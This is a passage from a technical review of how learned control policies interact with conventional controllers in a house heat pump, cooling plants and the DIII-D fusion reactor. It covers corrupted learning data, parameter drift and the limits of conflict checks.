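Suppose that, in the model, the house needs 5 kWh of extra heat to warm by 1 °C. The policy calls for 5 kWh, but the thermostat stops the heating after 3 kWh, and the house warms by only 0.6 °C. If the learning program attributes the 0.6 °C to the planned 5 kWh, it will calculate that 1 °C requires 8.3 kWh. The model's estimate of the house's heat capacity did rise during the trial, but it moved closer to the predictive controller's estimate, so the increase is not clear evidence of this error.

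Another parameter, the effective area through which sunlight warms the house, took a physically impossible negative value, implying that sunshine cooled the house. The cost weight on heat-pump power fell to zero, which Mulayim and colleagues could not explain. Most parameters were still changing when the month ended.

They suggest two causes: the mismatch with the thermostat and the lack of deliberate variation in the setpoints. The second resembles Åström's explanation of the drift in Rohrs's adaptive controller. In the house, the policy kept saving energy and did not behave erratically. Mulayim and colleagues attribute this to the model's fixed physical form, which restricted what the policy could learn.

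Communication failures were another risk. Faults in outside services or in the measurement system interrupted the policy five times, for about seven days in total. A setpoint command that is lost but logged as executed also corrupts the learning data, so Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data. This check would catch lost commands, but not a thermostat that accepts the setpoint and then stops heating early.

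### Effects on the other controllers

The evidence on neighbouring controllers in the four real stacks is sparse:

| Stack | Policy's output and interval | Evidence on the other controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling plants | Setpoints and on/off choices, every 5 minutes | Plant limits held about as often as under the rules; no data on how well the inner loops tracked |
| Indiana house | Thermostat setpoint, every hour | Backup heater starts on a cold day; the thermostat stopped heating early |
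| DIII-D | Beam and microwave power, every 50 milliseconds | No measurements of effects on other controllers |
| Fadhili | Not published | Operators' reports of a steadier process, without figures |

The most direct evidence comes from the house. On the cold day that Mulayim and colleagues show, the backup heater started once under the policy and three times under the baseline. On a warmer day, the policy raised the morning setpoint in two stages, which kept demand within the heat pump's capacity and avoided a large step that could trigger backup heating.

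The policy may therefore have reduced the demand on the backup heater, but the evidence is weak. On the cold day, the policy kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' preferred temperature, which by itself reduces the need for backup heat. The predictive controller, which kept the house warmer, also started the heater only once. The three controllers ran on days from different periods, which the researchers matched by eye for outdoor temperature.

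Luo and colleagues discarded the cooling-plant data from the hours just after each handover, when any disturbance from switching between the policy and the rules would have been greatest. That was sensible for a fair comparison of energy use, but the savings therefore can't be used to judge how smooth the handovers were.

At DIII-D, the beams could respond to each request before the policy changed it, because they need about 10 milliseconds to deliver a steady average power and the policy changed its request only every 50 milliseconds. Rothstein and colleagues describe a plasma run in which the policy controlled the heating, but leave the detailed results to a separate paper by Wakatsuki.

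PACMAN's check for conflicts is also limited. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes an output stage that resolves conflicts between controllers. In the version that Rothstein and colleagues describe, when two commands conflict, this stage sends neither and informs the operators. They call this naive and acknowledge, when discussing sensor errors, that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action.

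The check finds only direct conflicts. A controller that changes the beam power and another that steers the microwave mirrors pass the check, even though both affect the same plasma. The framework combines controllers that need to interact into one, so its designers have to recognise the interaction in advance.

None of these works documents an accident or a growing oscillation caused by interaction between a learned layer and a conventional controller. The clearest documented interaction is the thermostat's early shutdown, which distorted the learning data without making the house's temperature control unstable. The lack of reported failures is only weak evidence of safety. A valve may swing back and forth all afternoon with little effect on a plant's daily energy use, and most of the published results omit the measurements that would reveal such a failure, including tracking errors in the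 inner loops, time at actuator limits and the number of equipment starts.
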